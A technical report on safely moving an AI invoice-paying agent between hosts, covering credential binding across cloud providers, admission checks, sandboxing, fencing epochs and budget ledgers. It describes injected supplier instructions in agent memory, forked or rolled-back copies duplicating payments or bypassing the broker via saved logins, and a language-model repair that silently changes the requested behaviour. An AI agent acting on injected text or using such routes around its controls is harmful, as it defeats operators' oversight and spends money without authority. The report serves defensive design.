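| Instance (one running copy) | Which copy paid, so a fork appears under a second name | Medium: each start needs new permissions, and someone must remove the old ones |
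| Task | Which batch of invoices led to the payment | High: practical only if software creates and deletes the identities |

Microsoft limits some customers to 250 agent identities per template. The limit applies when another company's management software acts without a signed-in user. If the invoice agent handled 50 batches a day and used a new identity for each batch, it would reach the limit in five days unless the software deleted old identities.

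Google Cloud gives each deployed agent its own identity, which creates extra work for administrators. If an operator deletes an agent and deploys an identical one, the replacement gets a new identifier, and an administrator has to grant its permissions again. The old permissions remain in the customer's policies, inactive, until somebody removes them. To reduce this work, Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* suggests granting routine permissions, such as writing logs, to all agents in a project and granting access to data individually.

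Having too few identities causes a different problem, because agents get access they don't need. Red Hat deploys the same summarising program several times under different names, such as one for human resources documents and one for technical documents. If the copies shared one identity, each would need permission to read both kinds of document. An agent's name doesn't determine its access, so one called "summarizer-everything" would have none until someone wrote a policy for it.

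For an agent that moves, the best compromise is one lasting identity per agent, a new key per instance and a new token per task. The payment service can then grant permissions to a single name and still tell the copies apart with little administrative work, but only if it logs the certificate's hash and the token's number. Kasselman and colleagues similarly assign one identifier to each agent and put the details of each transaction in short-lived tokens.

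Existing software may first need migrating to agent identities. Microsoft's *Migrate agent-candidate workloads to agent identities* rates the effort as high because administrators have to register each program again, reassign its permissions and check that everything that depends on it still works.

### How three cloud providers tie credentials to an agent

Google Cloud comes closest to giving an agent credentials that work only on its current host. Each agent gets a SPIFFE identifier and a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. Access tokens for Google's services work only with that certificate. If someone presents a token from outside the agent's runtime environment, Google rejects it with a 401 authentication error.

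Customers can switch this protection off so that agents can share tokens, although Google strongly discourages it. The protection also covers only Google Cloud's own services. If an outside tool needs an API key, the agent retrieves the key from a Google vault, and a copy of the key would work on other hosts. If customers use the vault with two other Google products, Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, the gateway decrypts users' credentials and the agent never receives them.

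In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's identity service, an agent identity has no credentials of its own. Several agents share a template called a blueprint, which holds the credentials used to obtain their tokens. The hosting service first proves that it may use the blueprint and specifies which agent the token is for. Microsoft returns an intermediate token, which the service then exchanges for an access token.

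For that proof, Microsoft prefers a managed identity, a credential that Azure supplies to a machine or service so the customer has no password to store. Someone who copies an agent's files to a laptop then can't use them to request new tokens. In the later exchange, Microsoft checks that the intermediate token belongs to the right blueprint and agent, according to *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation. This exchange doesn't depend on the host.

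The final access token is usually a bearer token. Microsoft's sample token for an agent identifies the agent and its blueprint but has no `cnf` claim, and its timestamps give it a lifetime of 8 hours and 5 minutes. Microsoft's certificate-bound tokens are in private preview and work only for programs acting on their own behalf, so an invoice agent acting for the finance manager couldn't use them. In its advice on certificate-bound tokens, Microsoft recommends a one-hour lifetime, which would be a sensible limit for the bearer tokens too.

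Sharing a blueprint makes it easier to disable a group of agents at once, but anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials could get tokens for every agent in the group. Microsoft advises services to log the blueprint's identifier but not to base permissions on it, because granting permissions that way would give many agents access.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity is AWS's service for managing agents' identities and credentials. AWS automatically creates an identity for each agent that runs on its agent platform, and operators can manually create one for an agent that runs elsewhere. AWS's *interface IWorkloadIdentity* describes the identity as a stable one for consistent authentication across environments. That suits an agent that moves between hosts, but it means the identity isn't tied to a host.

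An agent requests a token for its identity from AWS. When no user is involved, the only input to AWS's *get_workload_access_token* is the agent's registered name. The request includes no key from the host to which AWS could tie the token. The agent can use the token to retrieve credentials for outside services from a vault. AWS restricts those credentials to the combination of agent and user that first obtained them. A copy of the agent with the same identity and user would match that combination. The copy would normally also need AWS credentials to request the token, and the company can restrict those to its own network.

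| | Google Cloud | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has the credentials | A certificate for each agent | A blueprint that agents share | The hosting environment's AWS credentials, and a vault for outside services |
| Key named in the agent's access token | Yes, by default | Not in the ordinary token | None supplied in the request |
| Whether a stolen token works from another host | No, for Google Cloud's own services | Yes, until it expires, unless another policy blocks it | Probably, if the thief also has suitable AWS credentials |
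| After a move to another region | A new deployment has a new identifier and needs new permissions | The identity can stay, within the same customer directory | The identity is meant to work across environments |

The wholesale company uses AWS, so it would have to bind credentials to hosts itself. It could run SPIRE on its Frankfurt and Dublin machines and use an authorisation server that issues certificate-bound tokens. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) records that Microsoft accepts identities from other platforms, so an agent on AWS can also get Microsoft tokens without a stored password. These tokens would still be bearer tokens unless the company had access to the preview.

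### Delegation to another organisation

Suppose a supplier in Cork keeps delivery records that the invoice agent needs to see. The supplier has an authorisation server, which would not normally accept a token from the wholesale company's server. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a two-step exchange. The agent first sends its current token to the wholesale company's server, which returns a signed grant addressed to the supplier's server. The agent then presents the grant to the supplier's server and receives an access token for the delivery records.

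The supplier's server has to trust the wholesale company's signing key. After the move to Dublin, the agent needs a new access token from Cork that names its new key, but the supplier doesn't have to change its permissions if the agent keeps the same name.

In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) examines cases where the companies have made no such arrangement, or where the agent passes the job to further agents. Token exchange doesn't let an outside company verify that each agent passed on no more authority than it had, or that nobody replaced the finance manager with someone else. Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism lets a company check both locally while also supporting revocation and a shared audit trail.

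Software can look up the public key of a company it has never dealt with, but it can't establish that the key belongs to the real supplier and not to a fraudster with a similar name. A person has to confirm this once, perhaps by checking a contract or phoning a known number. Later transactions can rely on that check, even after the supplier replaces its keys.

Another question is whether the supplier should check with the wholesale company on every request. The supplier would then learn at once if the company had cancelled the agent's authority. Reece wants to avoid these checks because they add delay, fail when the wholesale company's server is down, and let the wholesale company see each time its agent uses the supplier's system. That visibility could be intrusive when the agent acts for a private individual, but it would be useful evidence for a company trying to keep track of its own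 agent. Without these checks, the supplier has to work from a stored list of cancelled permissions and refuse requests when the list is too old.

Reece also requires a person to approve some actions at the moment they happen, and forbids any agent in the chain from dropping this condition. The approval must cover the exact action and be usable only once. If the finance manager approves a payment of 30 units just before the agent moves, the Frankfurt and Dublin copies can't both use her approval.

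Token exchange, certificate-bound tokens and DPoP are finished IETF standards, while WIMSE's proof tokens are still a draft. Kasselman and colleagues' recommendations and Reece's requirements are individual drafts, and Reece deliberately proposes no solution. Internet-Drafts last at most six months, so the April 2026 version of the draft on binding tokens to a connection expires in October 2026, and Reece's draft expires on 4 March 2027.

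Even a mechanism that met all of Reece's requirements would restrict the agent only when the agent acts through it. If the Dublin host also had the finance manager's saved login for the supplier's website, the agent could use that login and bypass the delegation. The supplier would see an ordinary visit from the finance manager, with nothing to identify the agent or limit what it could do.

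## Checks the receiving host makes before it admits an agent

Credentials tied to one host protect the payment service from stolen tokens, but they don't protect the Dublin host, which may receive files under the invoice agent's name from an impostor or from a Frankfurt machine that an attacker controls. So before the agent starts, a program on the Dublin host checks whether to admit it. The agent must have no control over that program.

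Hosts for mobile agents worked in a similar way. *D'Agents*, by Gray, Kotz and colleagues, describes a host that authenticates an agent's owner, uses the owner's identity to decide which resources the agent may access, and enforces that decision in a secure execution environment. An AI agent needs a few more checks because it brings a large and varied memory with it.

| Step | What it prevents | How a failure shows |
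|---|---|---|
| 1. Authenticate the sender | A stranger sends the host a program to run | The connection ends before any files arrive, and the log has an unknown or expired certificate |
| 2. Verify the move order | A forged, misdirected or old order starts a copy | The signature is wrong, the order names another host, or its number or time is no longer valid |
| 3. Compare code and state with their stated hashes | Someone changes the files on the way, or part of them goes missing | The two hashes differ for a named file |
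| 4. Reject state that would execute on loading | A data file runs commands as the harness opens it | The host finds a forbidden file type and leaves the file unopened |
| 5. Compare requested permissions with local limits | The agent uses powers in Dublin that it should have only in Frankfurt | The host returns a list of the permissions it won't grant |
| 6. Assign an isolated environment and resource limits | The agent reads other programs' data or uses up the machine | The host has no suitable environment or too little capacity |
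| 7. Start or refuse | An agent runs without the operator's knowledge, or fails to start and nobody notices | The deployment service receives a refusal that names the failed step, or no answer before a deadline |

The host can reject an unknown sender without accepting any files, and it can compute a file's hash without opening the file. If it keeps to this order, nothing from the sender runs until the host has checked it and prepared an isolated place for it. If the host refuses the agent, it should delete the files, because the agent's memory contains the company's purchase records.

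### The Wactorz system

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that makes many of these checks. A user types a request, such as counting the people a camera sees, and a language model writes a Python program to do it. The program runs on a main machine or on a node, which can be a small computer next to the sensors, and can move between machines. In the demonstration, a counter moved from a laptop to a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) and kept counting from the same total.

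Unlike the invoice agent, a Wactorz agent runs on a node that makes no calls to a language model. The model writes the agent's program but doesn't choose what the program does on the node, so checking the code reveals more about a Wactorz agent than about the invoice agent.

Kasnesis and colleagues report one run of one scenario, without systematic measurements. The run didn't include an attack on the checks, so Wactorz is useful mainly as a design that somebody has built and can explain in detail.

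### The sender and the move order

In Wactorz, the machines exchange messages through a broker, a program that relays them. The main machine signs its commands to a node, and the node's connection to the broker is encrypted. Each node has its own broker account with a list of what it may read and send. The main machine accepts a reply about an agent only from the node running that agent. An attacker who takes over one node therefore can't send replies about another node's agents or delete them, which might be possible if all the nodes shared an account.

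The wholesale company's deployment service has the same role as the main machine. The Dublin host has to authenticate two parties, because the service orders the move while the Frankfurt host may send the memory. The order could contain:

- a unique number and an expiry time
- the agent's name and the kind of event, in this case a move
- the source host and the destination host
- hashes of the agent's release and its memory
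- the permissions that the agent requests

The service can sign this order only after the agent has stopped, because the memory and its hash keep changing until then. Wactorz also stops an agent before transferring it, so that anything the agent saves while shutting down is transferred too.

An order with a valid signature may still be old. MySensors, a project for home-built sensor networks, describes a delayed replay, in which an attacker holds back a genuine signed message and delivers it later. Suppose an attacker holds back an order to run an agent in Dublin for 40 minutes, and the operator gives up and restarts the agent in Frankfurt. When the order arrives, the one-hour approval in the placement policy is still valid, so the Dublin host starts a second copy.

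To prevent this, the Dublin host can issue a nonce for the service to include in the order, and discard the nonce if no order arrives within a few minutes. It should also keep a list of used order numbers. Neither measure replaces fencing, because an order can be fresh and correctly signed while the Frankfurt copy is still running.

### Code, state and files that run when opened

When an agent leaves a node in Wactorz, the main machine takes only the agent's state from the node and supplies its own copy of the program, so it never runs code that a node sends back. The company could do the same by having the Dublin host fetch the signed release from the company's own store. An attacker who controlled the Frankfurt host could then send false data to Dublin, but not an altered harness.

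If a developer wrote the agent, the main machine sends its folder of Python files, and the node checks the folder against a hash in the signed command. The node also checks any trained models the agent needs, and it starts the agent only when every file is present. If the agent imports undeclared code from outside its folder, Wactorz refuses the move and names the import. The refusal comes before the old copy would stop, so the agent keeps working while someone fixes the problem.

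The folder's hash doesn't cover outside libraries, which the node installs separately. When a model writes an agent, Wactorz installs libraries from an approved list and prompts the operator about any others. Approving a library by name is a weaker check than comparing its contents with a hash.

The main machine's copy may also contain changes that no person has reviewed. If an agent keeps failing, Wactorz uses a language model to repair the code and saves the result. In the demonstration, the user had asked the counter to divide by zero when it reached ten. The repair removed the division, so the counter kept running but no longer did what the user had asked. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the operator to judge the new code. A node that checked the repaired version's hash would accept it.

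State needs a different check because it changes all the time. Wactorz sends simple values in JSON, a text format for data, and sends larger items such as arrays separately. The receiving machine checks each larger item against its SHA-256 hash. If the hash travels beside the file, someone who alters the file can also replace the hash. Putting the hash inside the signed order prevents this, but it can't reveal a change that the Frankfurt host made before computing the hash. This is one reason to keep the spending record outside the agent.

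Loading files in some data formats can run code. Python's pickle format, for example, stores objects together with instructions for rebuilding them, and those instructions can call almost any function. A pickle file labelled as the agent's notes could delete files or copy credentials as soon as the harness loads it. The host has to reject such a file by its format, because loading it for inspection could run the code.

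Wactorz applies this rule in one direction. The main machine may send a node a pickled model, but it never accepts one back. An agent that has to return must therefore save its model as a plain set of numbers. By default, Wactorz also limits an agent's state to 8 MiB and its larger items to 64 MiB, so a node can't fill the main machine's disk by sending back too much data.

AI agents often save small scripts for later use, or settings files that name a program to start. The Dublin host should treat these as code, even though an operator might think of them as part of the agent's memory. It can refuse them, or keep them as text that the harness may read but not execute. Keeping them as text is only partly effective if the agent has a tool for running commands, because the model could read the script and type it in again.

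### Kubernetes admission control

Many cloud operators run containers with Kubernetes, software that manages a group of machines called a cluster. To start a container, someone sends a description of it to the cluster's central server. According to the Kubernetes 1.36 documentation, the server authenticates the sender, checks their permissions, and then passes the description to programs called admission controllers. Mutating controllers can change the description before validating controllers accept or reject it. If any controller rejects the request, the whole request fails and the sender gets an error.

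The Dublin host can likewise change a request or reject it. If the host silently removed the invoice agent's permission to send email, the agent might start work and fail hours later when it tried to email a supplier. The Kubernetes documentation warns that users may be confused when what they get differs from what they tried to create. The host should therefore send the reduced list of permissions to the deployment service, which can accept it or cancel the move.

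One controller can query an outside service to check whether a container's image, the packaged program it runs, is acceptable. For the invoice agent, that service could look up the image's hash in the company's list of signed releases. Kubernetes leaves this controller off by default, and its sample configuration admits the container if the outside service fails. A company that requires signed releases should change this setting to refuse the container, even though a service outage could then prevent an agent from moving off a host with a failing disk.

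Requests to this service can include notes, such as a ticket number or an emergency request to override the policy. Kubernetes doesn't verify these notes. If the service trusted them, anyone who could start a container could bypass the image check by adding an override note. An override should depend on the two signatures that the placement policy requires for exceptions.

Machine labels need similar care. An optional controller called NodeRestriction prevents the program that manages each machine from changing certain reserved labels, but lets it change its own machine's region label. An attacker who controlled a machine in Virginia could therefore label it as being in Dublin. An operator who uses labels to choose hosts should put the approved location in a reserved label and turn on NodeRestriction.

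Admission controllers check a container's description but not the files in the storage it will use. They can refuse an unapproved image, but they won't detect a changed invoice record or a Python pickle file among the agent's notes. The operator has to add those checks, for instance in a small container that runs before the harness starts. Like cloud providers' region rules, Kubernetes can't tell whether an agent has been moved or forked.

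### Isolation and resource limits

Before Wactorz runs model-written code, a filter checks it for shell commands, file deletion and a function that executes text as code. Kasnesis and colleagues state that this filter is not a sandbox. A program can evade the filter by storing a forbidden function in a variable, or by deleting a file with a library that the filter allows. Agents within one Wactorz process have the same privileges and are not isolated from each other.

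Isolation in Wactorz therefore depends on where an agent runs. The operator can put code written by a model on a sandbox node, a container that holds none of the main machine's credentials and can reach only the broker over the network. Agents on the node can still reach other agents through the broker, so the node's account should allow only the messages its agents need to send. The invoice agent would also need network access to the model service and the payment service.

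An ordinary container is a fairly weak barrier because containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. According to Superuser, a publication about open infrastructure, a program that escapes its container reaches the host's kernel and can then attack the rest of the cluster.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, handles the container's requests to the operating system itself, and makes only limited requests to the real kernel. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, its purpose is additional defence against untrusted code that exploits kernel bugs. It does not affect what an agent does with permissions it already has.

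A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives the agent a separate kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon developed, leaves out unnecessary devices so that attackers have less to exploit and the machine starts faster. Kata Containers also uses virtual machines and works with Kubernetes. Using virtual machines can restrict the choice of host. For example, the Microsoft Azure example for Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents, needs machines that can run one virtual machine inside another.

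Even a strong boundary has openings that the operator creates on purpose. Docker runs agents in microVMs, where they have full administrator rights, but an agent can also write to a folder that the user shares directly with it, so it can damage the user's files without escaping the microVM. Docker also offers a mode in which the original folder is read-only and the agent works on a copy. A proxy outside the microVM adds credentials to the agent's requests, so the keys can stay on the host.

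Agent Sandbox helps operators apply such isolation consistently. Kubernetes (2026) introduced it because agents typically run as single copies with their own stored state, and spend much of their time idle. Agent Sandbox's *Overview* explains that the project manages these environments and leaves the isolation itself to software such as gVisor or Kata Containers. An operator can add a policy that refuses any environment with unsafe settings. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* includes these rules:

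- The container must use gVisor and must not run as the root user.
- It can't share the host's network, which also blocks access to the cloud's metadata server.
- It gets no credentials for the cluster's central server.
- It can't mount folders from the host.
- It must have limits on processor time and memory.

The metadata rule is especially useful for agents because a metadata server can supply a cloud machine's own credentials to programs running on it. An agent that reached the server could bypass the limits on its own token. But the ban on host folders may complicate the use of SPIRE. A harness usually contacts the SPIRE program through a file on the host, so the operator needs another safe connection or a gateway outside the container that presents the certificate.

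These rules apply to every container in the environment, including any that run briefly at startup. Otherwise, an attacker could put the dangerous settings in a startup container and leave the main one looking harmless. Agent Sandbox's automated tests check that the policy accepts one safe configuration and rejects 17 unsafe ones. They don't test whether gVisor can contain an attacker.

If the operator creates the environment directly, Kubernetes reports a refusal by returning an error such as "All Sandboxes must use 'runtimeClassName: gvisor'". If the operator uses a claim, which asks Agent Sandbox to supply an environment, the error appears in the log of the program that handles claims. A deployment service that checks only for returned errors might wait for an agent that will never start.

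Starting a new environment takes about a second, so Agent Sandbox can keep a pool of environments ready. With a pool, Kubernetes checks the settings when it fills the pool, before anyone knows which agent will use each environment. The checks on the invoice agent's order and memory still have to happen when the agent claims an environment.

Limits on each container don't limit how many containers someone can start. Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* describes a controller that adds up the resources in one division of a cluster and refuses a request that would exceed the total allowed. The Kubernetes documentation notes that such a controller may count a request that a later check rejects, so the count has to be corrected afterwards. For the same reason, an admission program that reserves capacity for the invoice agent would need to release that capacity if a later check refuses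 the agent.

### Using the agent's path as a reason to limit it

Suppose the Frankfurt disk fails over a weekend and the company uses its seven-day exception to run the agent on a contractor's machine. On Monday the agent moves to Dublin. The code comes from the company's store and the memory matches its hash, but the company knows less about the contractor's machine than about its own. The Dublin host can therefore give the agent less authority than if it had come straight from Frankfurt.

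The calculation extends the earlier intersection of permissions. Let Lᵢ be the most that the Dublin host allows an agent that has run on host i. After n earlier hosts, the agent's effective authority is

E = P ∩ G ∩ H ∩ L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ

For payments, the finance manager's limit is 5,000 units, the agent has 60 left, and the Dublin host's cap is 50. If Dublin allows only 10 for agents that have run on the contractor's machine, and sets no extra limit for agents from the Frankfurt host, the agent can pay up to 10, the lowest of these limits.

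Unlike the Dublin host's own cap, these limits should stay in place when the agent moves again, because they reflect doubt about the agent's memory, which moves with it. The operator could remove them by restoring a copy of the memory from before the weekend or by having someone review what the agent has added since then.

For this, the receiving host needs a reliable record of the agent's path. Jansen and Karygiannis describe one in which each host adds an entry naming itself and the next host, then signs a hash of that entry and the previous one. If the contractor removed its entry, the record would end with Frankfurt's entry, which names the contractor as the next host, and Dublin would detect the gap. The signature also makes it hard for a host to deny later that it had the agent. Checking the record takes longer as the path grows, but the invoice agent's path is short.

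A signed path is less reliable if a host is dishonest. The contractor could copy the agent to another machine, run it there, and bring the changed memory back, and the record would list only the contractor's own machine. The company could avoid relying on the hosts' entries by routing every move through a central server, as Wactorz does. That server wouldn't record this detour either, because the contractor wouldn't report it.

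Some older systems used simpler rules. IBM's Aglets, for example, refused agents from any host that the receiver hadn't listed as a trusted peer. A strict list like this would normally suit the invoice agent, which has only two approved places. Path limits are more useful in exceptional cases, when a strict list would block an agent that the company urgently needs.

To review the memory, the operator has to know which parts came from which host. The signature made in Frankfurt covers only the memory the agent had when it left. Jansen and Karygiannis describe ways to protect later additions. In one, the agent carries a series of secret keys, uses one on each host to compute a checksum of its results, and destroys that key before it leaves. A dishonest host later on the route can't change the earlier results without detection. The method fails if a host keeps a copy of the keys and the agent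 returns to that host or visits another that cooperates with it. Each of the invoice agent's hosts could instead sign the notes added while the agent was there, which would let Dublin set aside the weekend's notes and keep the rest.

### Why unaltered memory may still be unsafe

The path records the machines an agent has run on, but not who wrote the text it has read. The supplier's sentence about a new bank account could enter the agent's memory on a secure host in Frankfurt that was working correctly. The path would then give the host in Dublin no reason to limit the agent.

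The agent's path across hosts is still useful to check when a machine on it has had unusual inputs. Developers might use the test account to feed the agent fake invoices with hidden instructions, so notes from that account shouldn't reach an agent that can pay suppliers. An attacker on the contractor's machine could also have added his own text.

The hash doesn't detect this text either. If the Frankfurt host computes the hash after the agent reads the supplier's sentence, a match in Dublin confirms that the sentence arrived unchanged. The file may also be plain JSON, with nothing that runs when it is loaded. The danger arises later, if the model treats the sentence as an instruction, and state appraisal can't reliably predict whether it will.

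The operator could record the source of each note as well as the host where the agent wrote it. The Dublin host could then require approval for any payment that relies on bank details from a supplier's message. But recording sources is difficult once the model summarises several messages in one note. For example, the summary may keep the instruction "Use the new account for this supplier" but drop the reference to the original email.

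The Dublin host could also accept less of the agent's memory. It could take only fields with a fixed meaning, such as invoice numbers, amounts and payment dates, and discard the agent's free-form notes. The agent would lose some useful knowledge, perhaps that one supplier always rounds up its delivery charges. It would also have to reread the unfinished invoices, and if the supplier's invoice was among them, the same sentence would be back in its memory in Dublin. The payment service's list of registered accounts would still block the payment, whichever host the agent was on.

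## Transferring a running agent without duplicating its authority

The Dublin host's admission check can confirm that the invoice agent's files are genuine, but not that the agent in Frankfurt has stopped. As Zhao and Zhao point out, copies of an agent on two servers have the same identifier, so either copy can pass as the authorised agent. The operator therefore needs to record which copy may act and keep that record outside both copies.

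*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) distinguishes three operations that software often treats as one, loading a checkpoint (a saved copy of an agent's state). Copying the state only creates more data. Transferring write authority changes which copy may act, and restoring old content replaces recent memory with earlier memory. An operator who confuses these operations can fork an agent without noticing or bring an obsolete credential back into use.

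### The six phases of a migration

Zhao and Zhao's migration protocol has six phases. For the invoice agent, they would work like this:

1. Fence: the Frankfurt harness accepts no new invoices and finishes or cancels the one in progress. The operator raises the agent's authority epoch, a counter that shows which period of authority a request belongs to.
2. Checkpoint: the harness saves the agent's identity, code version, memory and unfinished invoices, and its place in each message queue.
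3. Validate: before changing anything in Dublin, the operator's software checks the hashes, file formats and history, and whether the new host has everything the agent needs.
4. Bind: the Dublin harness connects to the model service and the payment service, and gets its own credentials.
5. Rehydrate: the harness installs the memory and opens a new session with the model. It accepts no work while the memory is incomplete.
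6. Verify and resume: the harness runs health checks and takes up the new epoch. It also finds out what happened to any action with an unclear outcome, then continues the same tasks.

The fence has to come before the checkpoint. If the harness saved its memory first and then paid another invoice, the Dublin copy would have no record of the payment and might make it again.

If the transfer fails before the Dublin agent starts, the operator can resume the agent in Frankfurt, but only after confirming that no copy is active in Dublin. Once the Dublin agent has started, Frankfurt must stay fenced, even if its machine later reconnects. A person makes these decisions. The protocol has no automatic way for the two hosts to agree on which is in charge.

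### Why the payment service has to check the epoch

Suppose the Frankfurt agent acts under epoch 7. The fence raises the current epoch to 8, and the Dublin agent starts under epoch 9. If the payment service stores the highest epoch it has received, it can reject any request from Frankfurt marked 7.

Many systems use a lease instead, which is a permission that lapses unless its holder keeps renewing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a lease is not write authority. For example, the cloud provider might pause the Frankfurt machine for twenty minutes. The lease lapses, the operator starts the agent in Dublin, and then the Frankfurt process resumes halfway through a payment. It has not been notified that it lost its authority, so it sends the request. A check by the deployment service before it hands out work is too early to prevent this. The book recommends checking the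 epoch at the protected target, here the payment service. A single reliable database is enough to store the epochs for a modest number of agents.

Enoch, the program that Zhao and Zhao built, checks epochs only within its own installation. When an agent moves, the exported files include a minimum epoch, and the destination starts at an epoch higher than that minimum and any it has used before. No lock covers both hosts, and outside services such as Slack don't check Enoch's epochs. The wholesale company would have to add the epoch to its payment tokens and program the payment service to check it.

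### Evidence from moving real agents

Zhao and Zhao moved an agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, and the software verified 76 files on the way out and 77 on the return. The recorded epoch rose from 8 to 14 over their series of exports, activations and restarts of that agent. The old source stayed fenced after each handover.

A separate test moved a task in progress from a laptop to a desktop. On the laptop, a model put four records into a standard form, and the program saved the result and paused. The desktop imported nine files, checked the saved result against its hash, and added up the records, keeping the same task number. After that, the laptop's copy would not restart.

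The largest set of tests moved agents from Codex to Muse, a second system that supplied the model's reasoning through a file mailbox, and back again. Each agent had to add three ledger entries before the move and do a multiplication after it. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five matching controls in which the task paused and resumed on one host. Counting a qualifying run and one with a planned interruption, seven agents completed the round trip, and none of the 14 copies left behind after an export would run.

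In the planned interruption, the experimenters killed a Muse worker after it sent its request but before it got a reply. A second worker finished the task once, using a new request number. The program rejected a reply submitted with the old number.

These results show that the procedure can work, but give little evidence of how often it would. The tasks were simple arithmetic without tools, and an operator relayed Muse's messages and prompted it between cases. The interruption came while the worker was waiting for a model. Nobody tested a crash during an outside action such as a payment, which is the failure the wholesale company should worry about most.

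The refusals to restart also came from Enoch itself. Someone who copied the files before the export, or ran them with other software, might never encounter the fence. If that detached copy also had a working payment token, the protocol couldn't stop it. Zhao and Zhao say that stopping it would take fencing by the outside service, cancelled credentials or an external authority service.

### Dividing a budget between copies

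Zhu and Wang (2026) design such an authority service in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*. It is designed for agents that rewrite their own software, but its rules also suit an agent that changes hosts. Each authorised version of an agent is a "generation", with a fingerprint of its software and settings, one parent, and a number that is never reused. Two identical copies are therefore different generations, and permission given to one doesn't extend to the other.

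The prototype's fingerprint covers eight items, including the code, the choice of model and the memory policy, but none of them identifies the host. A move from Frankfurt to Dublin would count as a replacement with the same fingerprint and a new number, so the company itself would have to add the host to the record.

A ledger outside the agent records which generations of the agent are active. When a new generation replaces an old one, the ledger fences the old generation and activates the new one in a single transaction. If it made the two changes separately, a crash between them could leave both generations active, or neither. A broker checks every protected action against the ledger before allowing it.

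The ledger also prevents a fork from multiplying a budget. Let B be the original limit, c the amount already spent, and b₁ and b₂ the amounts that two new copies may spend. The rule is

c + b₁ + b₂ ≤ B

If the operator forks the invoice agent when it has spent 30 of its 100 units, the two copies' limits can total at most 70, perhaps 40 for the copy in Frankfurt and 30 for the one in Dublin. A system that checked each copy separately might give both a limit of 100, since neither would exceed the original's limit.

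| What the operator does | First copy can spend | Second copy can spend | Greatest total, with the 30 already spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the remaining 70 | 40 | 30 | 100 |
| Lets each copy rely on its own memory | 70 | 70 | 170 |
| Gives each copy the full limit | 100 | 100 | 230 |

When an agent forks in this model, the ledger fences the original and activates two or more children in the same transaction, so even a copy that stays in Frankfurt needs a new record and a new share of the budget.

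A permission such as "pay suppliers" is harder to divide than money. In the model, each permission has a limit on how many generations may have it at once. If the original grant allows only one, two children can't both have it. The prototype is stricter and never lets two active generations share a permission. To let both children pay suppliers, the company would need separate permissions from the start, such as one for German suppliers and one for Irish suppliers.

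Two copies could also split a forbidden combination of actions, with one reading confidential prices and the other sending external email. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, a single generation must be authorised for the whole action, including which data goes to which destination. The broker can enforce this only if it can trace where the data in the email came from.

### Why restoring an old version must not restore its authority

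Suppose the agent has spent 30 units of its 100-unit budget when its notes become corrupted, and the operator restores a checkpoint from Monday, when it had spent 10. If this also restored Monday's budget, the agent would have 90 units available, and its total spending could reach 120. Another restoration would release more money, because the suppliers keep what the agent has already paid them.

Zhu and Wang treat the restored version as a new generation that needs fresh approval. It can use the old software but doesn't inherit the previous generation's authority. In one test, an agent had consumed 90 of 100 units, and its successor could use only the remaining 10. For the invoice agent, the restored copy would have 70 units, whatever its memory contained.

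A budget doesn't stop a restored agent from repeating an action. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that restoring a checkpoint from just before an irreversible action led to a duplicate in all 10 trials, while none of the 10 trials without a restoration produced one. In the paper's payment example, the agent sends the payment again with a new reference number, so a service that checks only for repeated numbers would accept it. The wholesale company could avoid this by having the harness derive the reference from the supplier and invoice number, so that a repeated payment always has the same reference.

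An employee could also reuse an approval by rewinding an agent to the moment after a manager approved an action, then directing it to do something else. The service that checks approvals should therefore record each one as used, in a place that restoring the agent can't change.

### Tests of the authority ledger

Zhu and Wang wrote 32 cases, of which the ledger should allow 14 and refuse 18. It decided all of them correctly, whether commands arrived as direct calls or as messages. They also compared it with four simpler rules:

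| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any session that is still live | 14 | Allowed all 18 forbidden cases |
| Accept only software identical to the old version | 18 | Refused all 14 legitimate cases |
| Check each new version against its parent's limits | 29 | Missed a copied budget and two cases of inherited authority |
| Cancel authority along the delegation chain | 23 | Missed some forks, rollbacks, overlapping handovers and weakened controls |
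| Zhu and Wang's ledger | 32 | None |

The perfect score shows that the program follows its own rules. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases and reduced the competing approaches to simple rules, so the table does not rank real products. Only eight of the cases concern replacements, forks, rollbacks and similar events; the other 24 concern changes to an agent's software.

The crash test is more informative for a migration. The experimenters killed the program at 16 points while it was saving a handover to disk. It recovered to the state before the handover 12 times and to the state after it four times, never with both generations active or with neither. They also tried 32 orders of events in which two successors competed to replace one agent, and exactly one won each time.

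In a later test, with the ledger connected to Enoch, a descendant of an Enoch agent started in a new process. The broker allowed the descendant's action and refused the same action from its predecessor. These tests used a single ledger saving files to disk, so they don't show whether several ledgers on different machines could reach agreement. The prototype also doesn't authenticate the programs that send it commands.

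The guarantees hold only if every protected action passes through the broker. The company's own payment service can refuse any request the ledger doesn't support, but a fenced copy could still pay with a company card saved in a browser. The company should close any route that bypasses the broker.

### When the connection fails

If the deployment service keeps the authority record and the network fails during the move, what the operator should do depends on how far the handover has got.

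If the connection fails before the fence, the agent in Frankfurt still has its authority and can keep working. The operator should discard any memory already sent to Dublin and make a new checkpoint later, because the old one won't include a record of the payments the agent makes in the meantime.

If the transfer fails after the agent is fenced but before Dublin becomes active, neither copy may act. The handover designed by He and Yu includes this gap because it removes the old writer before activating the new one. If the Dublin machine is broken, the operator can choose another. The epoch goes up again while the agent is still fenced, so a delayed message can't activate the abandoned machine. Zhu and Wang's single transaction removes the gap from the ledger, but a network failure can still stop the Dublin host from receiving the message that it may start.

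The most confusing case is when the deployment service requests Dublin's activation and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, or the agent may already be running and only the reply was lost. Waiting longer doesn't show which happened. In He and Yu's design, each request has an identifier and one permanent result, so the service looks up the original request instead of sending a new one. If nobody can reach the record, the operator should leave Frankfurt stopped.

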